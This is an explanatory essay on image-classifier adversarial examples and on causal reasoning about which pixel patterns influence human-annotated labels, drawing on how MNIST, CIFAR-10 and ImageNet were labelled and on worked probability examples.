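# What counts as a causal feature when image labels are human perceptual judgments

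## Why is it unclear which pixel patterns cause a label?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "dog". Researchers have known since about 2013 that they can make even very accurate classifiers fail by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Some researchers think this happens because classifiers rely on patterns that do not cause the label. That explanation is hard to interpret because, in many collections of photographs, people chose the labels by looking at the same pixels.

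A neural network can correctly classify a photograph of a cat, then classify it as "dog" after someone adds a faint pattern to the pixels. The pattern is computed for that network and that photograph and is too weak to see, and a person who looks at the altered picture still says "cat". The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reports that such a pattern exists for virtually any picture that a network classifies correctly.

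### Classifiers, labels and attacks

The network is a function $f_\theta$ that maps an image's pixel values $x$ to one of a fixed number of labels, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, or weights. Training searches for weights that make the average penalty for wrong answers small over a set of example images. Each image comes with an annotated label, the class name that the dataset records for it. This label is often the judgment of an annotator, a person who looked at the image and picked a class. It can differ from the object class, which is what the photographed thing is. If an annotator mistakes a cat for a small dog, the annotated label is "dog" and the object class is still "cat". Training uses only the annotated label, and it rewards the network for matching that label using any pixel patterns that work, including ones that no annotator used.

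An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier errs although people would still give the original label. The attacker looks for a perturbation $r$, a list of small additions to the pixel values, that solves

$$\max_{r}\ \mathcal{L}(x+r,\,y;\,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|r\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty from training, $y$ is the correct label, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. $\|r\|_p$ measures the size of the change in one of several standard ways. Under the $\ell_\infty$ version, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. A common budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, which lets each value rise or fall by at most 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

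Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain that random noise fools most networks only when it is very strong. Networks are therefore fragile only to perturbations in particular directions, and the question is what makes those directions special.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Many researchers used to treat adversarial examples as accidents, a by-product of having thousands of pixels or too little training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that attackers exploit patterns that really do predict the label. To state this exactly they defined a feature as any function $f$ from images to real numbers, so that "how furry is this picture" and "how strong is this fine texture" both count. They worked with two classes, coded $y=+1$ and $y=-1$ (cat and dog, say), and scaled every feature to have mean zero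 and variance one. A feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho .$$

This is the average product of the feature's value and the label, over images and their labels drawn at random from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. It is positive when the feature tends to be high for cats and low for dogs.

A useful feature is also *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma>0$, if

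$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma .$$

The only new term is the infimum, the lowest value within reach. Before each multiplication, an attacker picks the most damaging change to the image from a set $\Delta(x)$ of allowed changes. If the average still stays positive, the feature is robust. A *useful, non-robust feature* has a $\rho$ clearly above zero but meets the robust condition for no $\gamma\ge 0$, so the attacker can push the average below zero and make the pattern point, on average, away from the right label.

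Whether a feature is robust can depend on the choice of $\Delta$. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, its usefulness is 0.3, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 30. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the attacker does the most damage by shifting every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, which subtracts $30\epsilon$ from the usefulness (ignoring the limits of the brightness scale). With a budget of 1/255, the loss is about 0.12, which leaves 0.18, so the feature is robustly useful. With a budget of 8/255, the loss is about 0.94, which leaves −0.64, so the same feature is non-robust even though the photographs and labels have not changed.

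People choose the budget so that the altered picture will look the same to them, which is why Ilyas and colleagues describe the features as non-robust "under a human-selected notion of similarity" and call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes the usual budgets as crude approximations that replace a person's actual tolerance for changes with a mathematically simple set around each image. So "non-robust" means something like "breakable by changes that researchers have decided should not matter". Both formulas are averages of a product and contain nothing causal, so a feature could pass or fail either of them whether or not it had any effect on the annotator.

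The definition of a useful, non-robust feature includes some features whose predictive part is entirely robust. For example, adding a large amount of a useless, easily altered pattern to a robustly useful feature produces a sum that still predicts the label but that an attacker can flip. The sum counts as useful and non-robust, even though only the robust feature in it is predictive. Ilyas and colleagues concede this but argue that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the whole explanation, because networks they trained on relabelled adversarial examples classified ordinary photographs well.

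Some adversarial examples exploit no predictive feature. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one trained network. They altered images to fool one network but not others trained in the same way from different random starting points. They then applied the mild random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training. About 86% of these images went back to the correct class, whereas images from an ordinary attack, transformed in the same way, kept the attacker's chosen class about 95% of the time. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuum. Their method also assumes that networks trained from different starting points end up with similar decision boundaries, which will not hold everywhere. Still, a single network's blind spot does not predict labels, so there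 is little point in asking whether it causes them, and the puzzle about causes concerns the patterns that do predict labels.

### The barometer

Changing a cause changes its effect, which is not true of a mere predictor. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) illustrates this with a barometer. Its needle predicts the weather very well, but moving the needle does not change the weather.

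A causal diagram represents such facts with a dot for each variable and an arrow from each variable to any variable it affects. For the barometer, one arrow runs from air pressure to the needle and another from air pressure to the weather, but no arrow joins the needle to the weather. Air pressure is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other. Turning the needle by hand is an intervention, which sets one variable from outside and leaves that variable's causes, here the air pressure, unchanged.

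Some made-up numbers show the difference. Let pressure be low on half of all days, and let it rain on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. Let the needle track the pressure perfectly. Someone who reads a low needle should then expect rain with probability

$$P(\text{rain}\mid\text{needle low}) = 0.8 .$$

Someone who has just pushed the needle down by hand has learned nothing about the pressure and should expect

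$$P(\text{rain}\mid do(\text{needle low})) = 0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.1 = 0.45 ,$$

where "do" marks an intervention. That is exactly the chance of rain on any day. Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, use the gap between two such quantities as their measure of a confounding effect. Here the gap is 0.35.

Chalupka and colleagues add that a person who sees the barometer needle may take an umbrella because of it. If someone else pushes the needle down on a fine morning, that person will still take the umbrella. The needle's position therefore causes the person to take an umbrella but doesn't cause rain, so it makes sense to ask whether the position is "causal" only if we specify the effect.

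Painting pointed ears and whiskers onto a picture of a dog would not turn the dog into a cat or change the result of its blood test, but an annotator might well label the picture "cat". If the prediction target is the object class or some other measurement of the animal, no pattern in the picture causes it. But pixels can cause the target if it is what an annotator writes down after looking at the picture.

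### Two claims that seem to conflict

Suppose the target is the annotated label and the annotator saw only the picture. The causal diagram is then a chain from the cat to the pixels to the label. According to *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019), the image causes the annotation if digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation. It could, since an annotator shown a dog in place of the cat would write "dog". This leads to the claim that **the annotator saw the pixels, so every predictive pattern in them is upstream of the label**. A barometer's needle can predict the weather without causing it because air pressure affects the weather without acting through the needle. That explanation does not seem to apply here, because the cat affects the label only through the picture.

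Some papers on adversarial examples make the opposite claim, that **the patterns that fool networks are non-causal**. Tang and colleagues postulate that non-robust features are confounding effects, correlations created by "related but non-causal features". For example, a classifier might identify a handwritten "1" by counting vertical edges. These edges accompany the digit, but an attacker can add a few stray ones far more easily than redraw it. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) divide the causes of an image into content and style, and reach a similar conclusion from human behaviour. They reason that adversarial perturbations do not affect people's decisions, but would if they changed anything relevant to the task. They infer that the attacker must have changed only nuisance factors, which do not cause the label.

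This argument is stronger than it may appear because it has the form of an intervention. The attacker changes the pixels, and the person's answer stays the same. Moving a barometer's needle by hand and seeing no change in the weather would show in the same way that the needle doesn't affect the weather.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) rejects the idea that images cause labels. It argues that if they did, the mapping from image to label that a network learns should be stable, yet attackers break it easily. It proposes instead that hidden factors in the world cause both the image and the label. This inference seems too quick, because attackers break the network's mapping, which can differ from the human labelling function. That function gives the label people would assign to any image shown to them, including images that no dataset contains, and in the cat case it gave the right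 label before and after the attack. A fooled network is evidence that training did not recover that function. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* comes closer to this view when it says that adversarial examples should be harder to find if the predictor approximates the causal mechanism.

Both claims can naturally be kept by reading "non-causal" as "not used by human perception". The picture as a whole causes the label, because a different picture would have produced a different label. But a picture contains many predictive patterns, and perhaps only some of them influence the annotator. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives the example of a knitted texture that strongly predicts sweaters. People do not rely on it, probably because other features predict even better and are easier to recognise from a distance. The paper then concludes that networks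 often fail to learn the "causal role" of features, as though a feature that people do not rely on obviously had no causal role.

The patterns that attackers alter may be the same as the patterns that do not cause the human label. The cat photograph does not establish this, partly because of how researchers choose perturbations. Tang and colleagues define a valid perturbation budget as one that leaves the causal effect of the image on the label unchanged. Any change within that budget is therefore harmless to the human label by definition, and calling it non-causal adds nothing. Tang and colleagues see a related circularity in the work of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial examples are what distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, then saying that attackers exploit non-robust features comes close to saying that attackers exploit whatever they can exploit. To avoid this circularity,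 Tang and colleagues suppose that some mechanism in human vision deliberately ignores these patterns. Experiments on a network alone could not confirm that conjecture.

The size of the change also matters. If a person still says "cat" after one faint change to one photograph, her answer is equally compatible with her vision not using the pattern at all and with her vision using it whenever it is strong enough to see. In the second case, a change of eight brightness steps was too small to change her answer, but a change of eighty might have done so.

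## Where do image labels come from, and does the image cause them?

The argument that every predictive pattern in a picture is upstream of its label assumes that an annotator looked at the picture and that nothing else affected what she wrote down. Few of the best-known datasets were labeled this way. In some, the class name existed before the picture did. In others, a search engine used the class name to find the picture, and people then only confirmed or rejected the match. These differences change the causal diagram and explain much of a long disagreement over whether images cause labels or labels cause images.

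### Digits that people copied from a form

MNIST is a set of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and for many years it was the standard first test of an image classifier. Its digits come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was interested in machines that could read handwritten census forms. *EMNIST* (2017) explains that NIST collected the characters on standardised forms with instructions for what to write in each box, then cut the individual characters out of the scanned pages. According to NIST, this produced 814,255 characters from 3,699 forms.

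The class of a "4" in this collection came before its pixels. The writer read a printed instruction to write a 4, decided to write one, and marked the paper. The causal diagram therefore has an arrow from the instruction to the writer's intention and another from the intention to the pixels. If NIST had simply recorded what each box was supposed to contain, editing a scan would not change the recorded class.

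People also checked the characters by eye, and NIST reports that this left an error rate of about 0.1% in the recorded classes. If a checker reads a sloppy 4 as a 9 and changes the class, the pixels have affected the label. The labels of neat digits also depend on the pixels, even though checking didn't change them, because a checker who found a clear 7 filed under "4" would presumably have corrected it. So the digit the writer had in mind caused the image, and the image had some influence on the class that NIST recorded.

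A digit's class helps determine its pixels, but handwriting habits and cropping methods can also leave traces that have nothing to do with the class. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed how MNIST's makers had processed the NIST scans, to trace each digit to its writer. NIST's original training digits came from 2,000 Census Bureau employees and its test digits from 500 high school students. An early evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations found the students' digits significantly harder to classify. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) points out that NIST also used different methods to crop the two groups' digits from their forms.

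MNIST's makers mixed digits from the two groups of writers in both the training set and the test set (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues object to this kind of shuffling because it discards information about which patterns stay the same across groups of writers.

### Photographs that a search word found

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as "dog", "frog" and "truck". Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, started from a huge collection that other researchers had gathered by typing English nouns into image search engines. Each picture already had a rough label, the noun used to find it. Krizhevsky paid students to look through the pictures for each class and remove the wrong ones. They were to keep a picture only if it showed one prominent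 example of the class and the class name was among the first answers a person would give to "What is in this picture?"

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) applied the same idea on a far larger scale in *ImageNet*. They took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They entered the words for each class into several search engines, along with related words and translations to find more pictures. They then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the definition of one class and a batch of candidate pictures, and marked the pictures that contained such an object. Several workers judged each picture, with more votes for classes on which people tended to disagree. The version most researchers use has 1,000 classes.

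In both datasets the search word comes first, and the diagram has three arrows:

- One runs from the search word to the picture, since a different word would have returned a different picture.
- One runs from the picture to the worker's answer, since she would reject a truck that turned up in a search for "dog".
- One runs from the search word to the worker's answer, since the word determines the question. The same photograph of a spaniel gets a "yes" if the question is about dogs and a "no" if it is about trucks.

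If the answer is "yes", the search word becomes the picture's annotated label. Otherwise the picture is discarded, at least under that name. Workers never supply class names themselves.

### Captions that were already on the page

Some much larger datasets have no annotators. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP, a network that matches images with text, on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built *LAION-5B*, a public dataset of more than five billion image-text pairs, from alt text, the short description of an image in a web page's code. They used CLIP to score how well each image matched its text and dropped the low-scoring pairs, roughly 90%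 of the candidates.

A caption writer may have taken the photograph, copied a product name from a catalogue or looked only at the picture. In the first two cases, the object affects the caption through a causal path that bypasses the pixels. For example, the caption "our cat Milo, aged 12" gives a name and an age that nobody could learn from the photograph.

The filter complicates the diagram further, because the picture and the caption both affect whether the pair stays in the dataset. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) describes a simpler case, in which cows appear with grass and camels with sand because the animal and the background both influence which photographs enter the dataset. A CLIP filter could select on subtler patterns, because CLIP's scores depend on the pixel patterns it learned, which may include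 some that people do not use. Pairs with those patterns are more likely to be kept, so a pattern could predict a caption partly because of the filter.

### How often another name would have done

The search word matters most when several class names fit the same picture. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens. They used trained networks' guesses to add candidate labels to 10,000 of ImageNet's validation pictures, which researchers use for testing. They then asked new workers a version of ImageNet's original question separately for each candidate: does this picture contain such an object? For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers said "yes" to some other label at least as often as to the one ImageNet records.

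This is partly because many photographs show several things. When the researchers showed workers the plausible names together and asked for one name per object, the workers found objects from more than one class in over a fifth of the pictures. But even when people saw a single object, they had often accepted several names for it, sometimes as many as ten.

This experiment comes close to an intervention on the search word, because the researchers change the proposed name while the picture stays the same. It suggests that a large minority of the pictures could easily have received a different label if a different search had found them. It doesn't show that the workers were careless, since "yes" is the right answer for both "laptop" and "desk" when a photograph shows a laptop on a desk. The 40% also includes pictures for which workers accepted two names equally often.

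Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures. Several networks proposed labels, and five people judged the proposals for each picture where any network disagreed with ImageNet. This left 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures and none for the other 3,163. Some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", overlap so heavily that even careful labelling could not separate them. About half of the pictures skipped human review because every network agreed with the original label, so the procedure would have kept any mistake that all the networks had learned from ImageNet.

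Plain errors are rarer than pictures with several good names. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used trained networks to flag test images whose recorded labels looked wrong. Five workers then saw each flagged image and could choose the recorded label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted an error if fewer than three of the five accepted the recorded label. They found the following numbers of errors:

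| Dataset | Images in the test or validation set | Confirmed label errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 54 | 0.54% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 2,916 | 5.8% |

These are minimum counts, since nobody checked the images that the networks did not flag. Deng and colleagues originally reported that 99.7% of labels in a sample of 80 ImageNet classes were correct, which is hard to reconcile with an error rate near 6%. Part of the gap probably comes from the question workers were asked, because a worker may accept a name shown alone but reject it when she sees a better one next to it.

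Later audits have found more problems of both kinds. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed by hand every mistake that a few of the best networks still made on ImageNet when the labels allowed several answers per picture. They concluded that nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes.

Most of this work compares one set of ordinary people's judgments with another, so it gives little evidence about whether the annotated label matches the object class. *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) came closer to testing this by having ecologists examine the 13,450 validation pictures in ImageNet's 269 wild-animal classes. The ecologists found that 12% of the labels were wrong, and in some classes more than 90%. Such errors would be expected if workers who do not know the species read a short definition, see a roughly similar animal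 and click "yes". But the ecologists also worked from photographs, so they could also be wrong about the animal.

### The search word as a confounder

ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook" computers, which makes it easy to see how a search word could produce a non-causal pattern. Let half of the candidate pictures come from each search. Suppose that the word "notebook" turns up more shop photographs, so that 80% of its results have a plain white background, compared with 20% of the results for "laptop". Suppose also that workers accept nine out of ten pictures, whatever the word and whatever the background. Among the white-background pictures that stay in the dataset, the share with the label "notebook" is then

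$$P(\text{"notebook"}\mid\text{white}) = \frac{0.5\times0.8\times0.9}{0.5\times0.8\times0.9+0.5\times0.2\times0.9} = 0.8 .$$

Now let someone replace every background with white after the search but before the worker sees the picture. The search word stays the same and so does the worker's answer, which gives

$$P(\text{"notebook"}\mid do(\text{white})) = 0.5 .$$

The white background predicts the label but has no effect on it. The search word is a confounder, as air pressure was in the barometer example. It influences the background, and also the label by a route that does not pass through the image. A pattern in the pixels can therefore predict the label without influencing it, even if the annotator saw every pixel.

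The worker in this example can easily see the white background, but it doesn't affect her answer, and none of the answers she could give would have changed the label from "notebook" to "laptop". So "non-causal" can't simply mean "invisible to people" in a dataset like ImageNet.

The numbers are invented, and the size of the effect in ImageNet is unclear. The effect should be small where people easily tell the classes apart, because a student checking CIFAR-10 would throw out a ship that turned up in a search for "frog". The search word also can't fully explain adversarial examples, since attackers easily fool ordinary networks trained on MNIST, where no search took place.

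Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, analyse similar confounding in product reviews. The task is to predict from a review's text whether a reader called it helpful. Cheerful people may write cheerful reviews and also be more likely to call a review helpful. If book reviews attract more cheerful people than electronics reviews do, a cheerful tone will predict the label better for one product type than for the other. Wang and Veitch assume that the common cause does not distort the relation between the label and the part of the input that should matter, here the substance of the review. That assumption is harder to justify for ImageNet, because the search word influences both the background and the object in the picture.

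### Which way does the arrow point?

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call a prediction task anticausal if the goal is to infer a cause from its effect. Arjovsky and colleagues recount a lecture in which Schölkopf gave MNIST as an example, because the pixels are an effect of the concept that led the writer to draw the digit. This account fits the forms NIST used to collect the handwriting almost exactly, if "the label" means the digit the writer intended.

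*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* relays another argument for the anticausal view, based on training with a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Let $P(X)$ be the distribution of images and $P(Y\mid X)$ the probability of each label given an image. The argument is that if images cause labels, $P(X)$ should contain no information about $P(Y\mid X)$, so extra unlabelled images should not help. If labels cause images, $P(X)$ reflects the classes, so unlabelled images can help, and in many experiments they do.

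That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the argument assumes that the distribution of images is unrelated to the labelling rule. People learned the word "cat" in a world full of cats, so the boundaries between their labels tend to fall where the animals themselves differ. Unlabelled photographs of cats and dogs could therefore help a network find those boundaries, even if annotators wrote every label after looking only at pixels.

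Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two invented graduate students, Eric and Irma, in which Eric disagrees with Schölkopf. Eric thinks that most image classification is causal, because the machine predicts what people write after they look at the pixels. Datasets often combine several people's answers, so he expects the label to be close to a fixed function of the picture, which should keep working when the pictures come from a new source. Irma agrees that this would explain why ordinary training does so well, but she gives exceptions, such as an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy.

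Eric's view fits a dataset in which annotators see a picture and choose freely among all the class names. It fits ImageNet less well, because there the search determines the name and workers only vote on whether it applies. Repeated votes make that yes-or-no answer more reliable, but not the choice of name. If workers would accept "laptop" and "notebook" equally readily, a hundred votes would not settle which one is recorded.

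The same paper also contains a dataset in which the label does cause some of the pixels. To make Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 another, then switched a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green according to its label. The colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test set. An ordinary network reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% on the test images, because it relied on colour. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% on the test images.

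Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, remark that datasets with human labels may contain no features caused by the label. They therefore built versions of Colored MNIST in which colour predicted the label for other reasons. On these they compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization, Arjovsky and colleagues' method, which looks for patterns whose relation to the label is the same across several data sources. The two methods did about equally well when the correlation came only from how images were selected. When it came from a confounder or from the label itself, ordinary training did poorly however much data it had, and invariant risk minimization did much better. Two datasets of similar-looking pictures can therefore need different training methods if their causal diagrams differ.

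Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, argue that properties of the scene, such as an object's shape, cause the picture and the label separately, and that neither causes the other. They imagine a photographer who photographs an object and writes down its label. Distracting the photographer may spoil the label but does not change the picture. Breaking a sensor in the camera spoils the picture but does not change the label, since the photographer can still see the object. Replacing the object changes both. *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (2022) uses a similar diagram, in which a hidden "concept vector" produces both the label and the core features of the object in the picture.

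This seems right for a photographer who captions her own work, so it is a reasonable model of some web captions. Liu and colleagues extend it to people who label pictures they did not take, arguing that these people grasp the object's shape directly when they see the image. The extension is less convincing, because the image is a cause of these people's labels. If the camera breaks so badly that the picture shows only grey noise, an annotator who depends on the picture can no longer recognise the shape, and her label will change.

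*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* bases its common-cause view partly on another argument about interventions, which uses "label" in two senses. It argues that changing an image changes its label and changing a label changes the image, and since causes cannot run in a circle, some hidden factor must be responsible for both. The label that changes the image is the instruction given to the writer. If NIST had printed "7" instead of "4" on a form, the writer would have produced a different image. The label that depends on the image is the recorded class, and changing it from "4" to "7" in MNIST's finished label file changes no image. The instruction comes before the image and the recorded class comes after it, so there is no circle to explain.

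### Which variable is "the label"?

Much of the dispute disappears if the diagram has separate variables for the object's class and the annotated label, as in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020). That paper assumes that an unobserved true class causes the image's features, and that a person then uses those features to assign the recorded label. Schölkopf's arrow runs from the class to the image, and Eric's runs from the image to the label. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* likewise accepts that looking at a picture causes a person to label it "cow", but it models the process by which the cow produced the pixels.

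Liu and colleagues considered a chain from the true class through the image to the recorded label, but objected to its implication that the true class and the recorded label are independent once the image is known. This implication seems correct for an annotator who saw only the picture, because everything she knew about the animal came from the picture. It fails for a photographer who was present, and it can fail for ImageNet, where the search word may have come from a web page whose author knew which species the photograph showed.

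The choice of variable also affects what a classifier should answer when a picture is ambiguous. Liu and colleagues give the example of a handwritten mark that could be a 3 or a 5. Suppose that people who mean a 3 and people who mean a 5 produce this mark equally often. If the forms ask for the two digits equally often, the probability that the writer meant a 3 is 0.5. If the forms ask for a 3 four times as often as for a 5, it is

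$$P(\text{meant 3}\mid\text{mark}) = \frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2} = 0.8 .$$

The mark is the same in both cases, but the best guess about the writer's intention depends on the forms. An annotator who sees the mark but knows nothing about the forms would presumably give the same answer both times. So when the forms change, a classifier that predicts intentions needs adjusting, but one that predicts this annotator's answers does not. But if annotators come to expect more 3s, their answers to ambiguous marks may shift too. Liu and colleagues cite differences in annotators' expectations as one reason not to assume a fixed rule from pixels to labels.

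## If the image causes the label, which of its features are causes?

If an annotator sees only a picture, the whole picture causes her label, but some of the patterns that predict the label may have no effect on it. Similarly, a red pill can cure a headache even if its dye does nothing, and the dye will still predict the cure if only the pills containing the drug are red.

Chalupka and colleagues, who used the barometer example, developed a theory of which features of an image cause a behaviour. The behaviour can be any response to the image, such as a person's label, an animal's movement or the firing of a nerve cell.

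### Pixels make up features

Chalupka and colleagues argue that pixels constitute a feature such as "has pointed ears", as atoms constitute a table, and do not cause it. In a causal diagram that runs from pixels to feature to label, they therefore reject the first arrow, because the feature describes the picture and is not a later effect of it. One thing can cause another only if someone could change the two independently, at least to some extent, and nobody can remove the ears from a picture while leaving every pixel as it was.

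An intervention is harder to define on an image feature than on a part of an instrument, because image features share pixels. Someone can move a barometer's needle without changing the rest of the instrument, but removing the ears from a picture requires repainting pixels that also determine its fur, brightness and outline. Chalupka and colleagues therefore start with interventions on whole images and work towards features.

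### Sorting images by their effects

Let $T$ be a behaviour that either occurs ($T=1$) or doesn't ($T=0$). The theory assumes that $T$ comes after the image and that the image does not depict it. Colored MNIST violates the assumption about order, because its makers used each digit's label to choose its colour. Hidden conditions in the world produce the image, and some of them may also affect $T$ other than through the image.

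To manipulate the image is to replace it with some image $i$ while leaving the hidden conditions $h$ as they were. The probability of the behaviour is then

$$P(T=1\mid man(i))=\sum_h P(T=1\mid i,h)\,P(h).$$

Swapping in image $i$ gives no information about the hidden conditions, so each condition counts in proportion to how common it is overall. Someone who merely comes across image $i$ should instead weight each condition by how often it occurs with that image, which gives the ordinary conditional probability $P(T=1\mid i)$.

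Chalupka and colleagues illustrate the difference with small black-and-white images and two hidden coin tosses. If the first coin lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar. If the second lands heads, it contains a horizontal bar. The behaviour becomes more likely when the image contains a horizontal bar, and also when the first coin lands heads, but the vertical bar itself has no effect. With some made-up probabilities, the four kinds of image look like this:

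| Image contains | First coin | $P(T=1)$ for someone who finds the image | $P(T=1)$ after someone inserts the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | Tails | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Horizontal bar only | Tails | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Vertical bar only | Heads | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Both bars | Heads | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The *observational partition* groups images that have the same value in the third column, so here it has four groups. The *causal partition* groups images that have the same value in the last column. It has only two groups, images with a horizontal bar and images without one. (Chalupka and colleagues prove that the causal partition almost always merges whole observational groups without splitting any.)

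The *visual cause*, $C$, indicates which causal group an image belongs to. The *spurious correlate*, $S$, distinguishes the observational groups within a causal group. In this example, $C$ is the presence of a horizontal bar and $S$ is the presence of a vertical bar. Together they contain all the information the image provides about $T$, and Chalupka and colleagues prove that no more compact variable does.

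The vertical bar predicts the behaviour better than the horizontal bar does. The behaviour occurs for 70% of images with a vertical bar and 20% of images without one, compared with 55% and 35% for the horizontal bar. But drawing a vertical bar on an image doesn't change how the coin landed, so it doesn't make the behaviour more likely.

Chalupka and colleagues define an intervention on a feature $C$ as replacing the image with another that has the new value of $C$ and the same value of $S$. For example, adding a horizontal bar to an image with a vertical bar counts as an intervention only if the vertical bar remains.

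The split between $C$ and $S$ doesn't always separate causal from non-causal information. In an appendix, Chalupka and colleagues consider images that are either all black or all white, with a hidden condition that affects both the colour and the behaviour. Suppose that the condition holds half the time, and that 90% of images are black when it holds and 10% when it doesn't. Let the probability of the behaviour be 0.2, plus 0.3 if the image is black and 0.4 if the condition holds. The behaviour then has probability 0.86 when someone observes a black image and 0.24 when they observe a white one. If someone chooses the colour instead, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.40. Both partitions have the same two groups, so $S$ contains no further information, even though about half of the difference between 0.86 and 0.24 comes from the hidden condition.

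The search words used to collect ImageNet's images could make features that workers do use, such as an object's shape, predict the recorded label more strongly than they cause it.

### A texture that annotators ignore

Chalupka and colleagues describe MNIST and every other standard vision dataset as "already causal data", because people assign the labels in an experimental setting. That is too generous to ImageNet, but it is right for annotators who see only the picture, choose freely among the labels and know nothing else about where the picture came from. No hidden condition can then reach the label by going around the picture, so for every image $x$ and label $Y$

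$$P(Y\mid man(x))=P(Y\mid x).$$

The observational and causal partitions are now identical, and no spurious correlate is left. This does not imply that every predictive pattern in an annotated picture is a cause of its label, as a small invented example shows.

Let a picture's shape $C$ be 1 (cat) or 0 (dog) with equal chance. A fine texture $F$, also 1 or 0, matches the shape in 95% of pictures. Annotators read the shape correctly 98% of the time and ignore the texture. The texture alone then predicts the label $Y$ with probability

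$$P(Y=F)=0.95\times0.98+0.05\times0.02=0.932 .$$

But for someone who already knows the shape, the texture adds nothing:

$$P(Y=1\mid C=1,F=1)=P(Y=1\mid C=1,F=0)=0.98 .$$

Replacing the cat texture in a picture with dog texture, while leaving the shape alone, does not change how likely the annotator is to write "cat". Doing this to every picture in the collection would not change any labels.

The texture predicts the label because the animal produces both the texture and the shape, and the shape determines what the annotator writes. The animal is therefore a confounder of the texture and the label, as air pressure is of a barometer's needle and the rain. This is possible even though the animal affects the label only through the picture, because it can do so through the shape while the texture merely accompanies it.

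A network that read shapes perfectly would have no use for the texture. Suppose instead that a network reads the shape correctly 90% of the time, with errors that do not depend on the texture. When it reads "cat" but the texture is a dog's, the probability that the shape really is a cat's is

$$P(C=1\mid \text{reads }1,\,F=0)=\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.95}\approx0.32 .$$

The best guess is "dog". Such conflicts occur in 14% of pictures, and the network does best if it always follows the texture. It then agrees with the annotators 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% if it follows its own reading of the shape. Training therefore rewards following the texture, even though the annotators never use it.

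When shape and texture conflict, following the shape gives the better prediction only if the network identifies the shape correctly in more than 95% of pictures. Even at 99%, a conflicting texture would still lower the network's probability of "cat" from almost 1 to about 0.84.

If an attacker reverses the texture in every picture, a network that follows the texture falls from 93.2% agreement to 6.8%, while the annotators give the same labels. If the attacker can do this within the perturbation budget, $F$ is a useful, non-robust feature by the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues. With both variables coded as +1 and −1, its usefulness is 0.864 before the attack and −0.864 after it. If the budget is too small to change the texture, $F$ is robustly useful, although it still has no effect on the labels.

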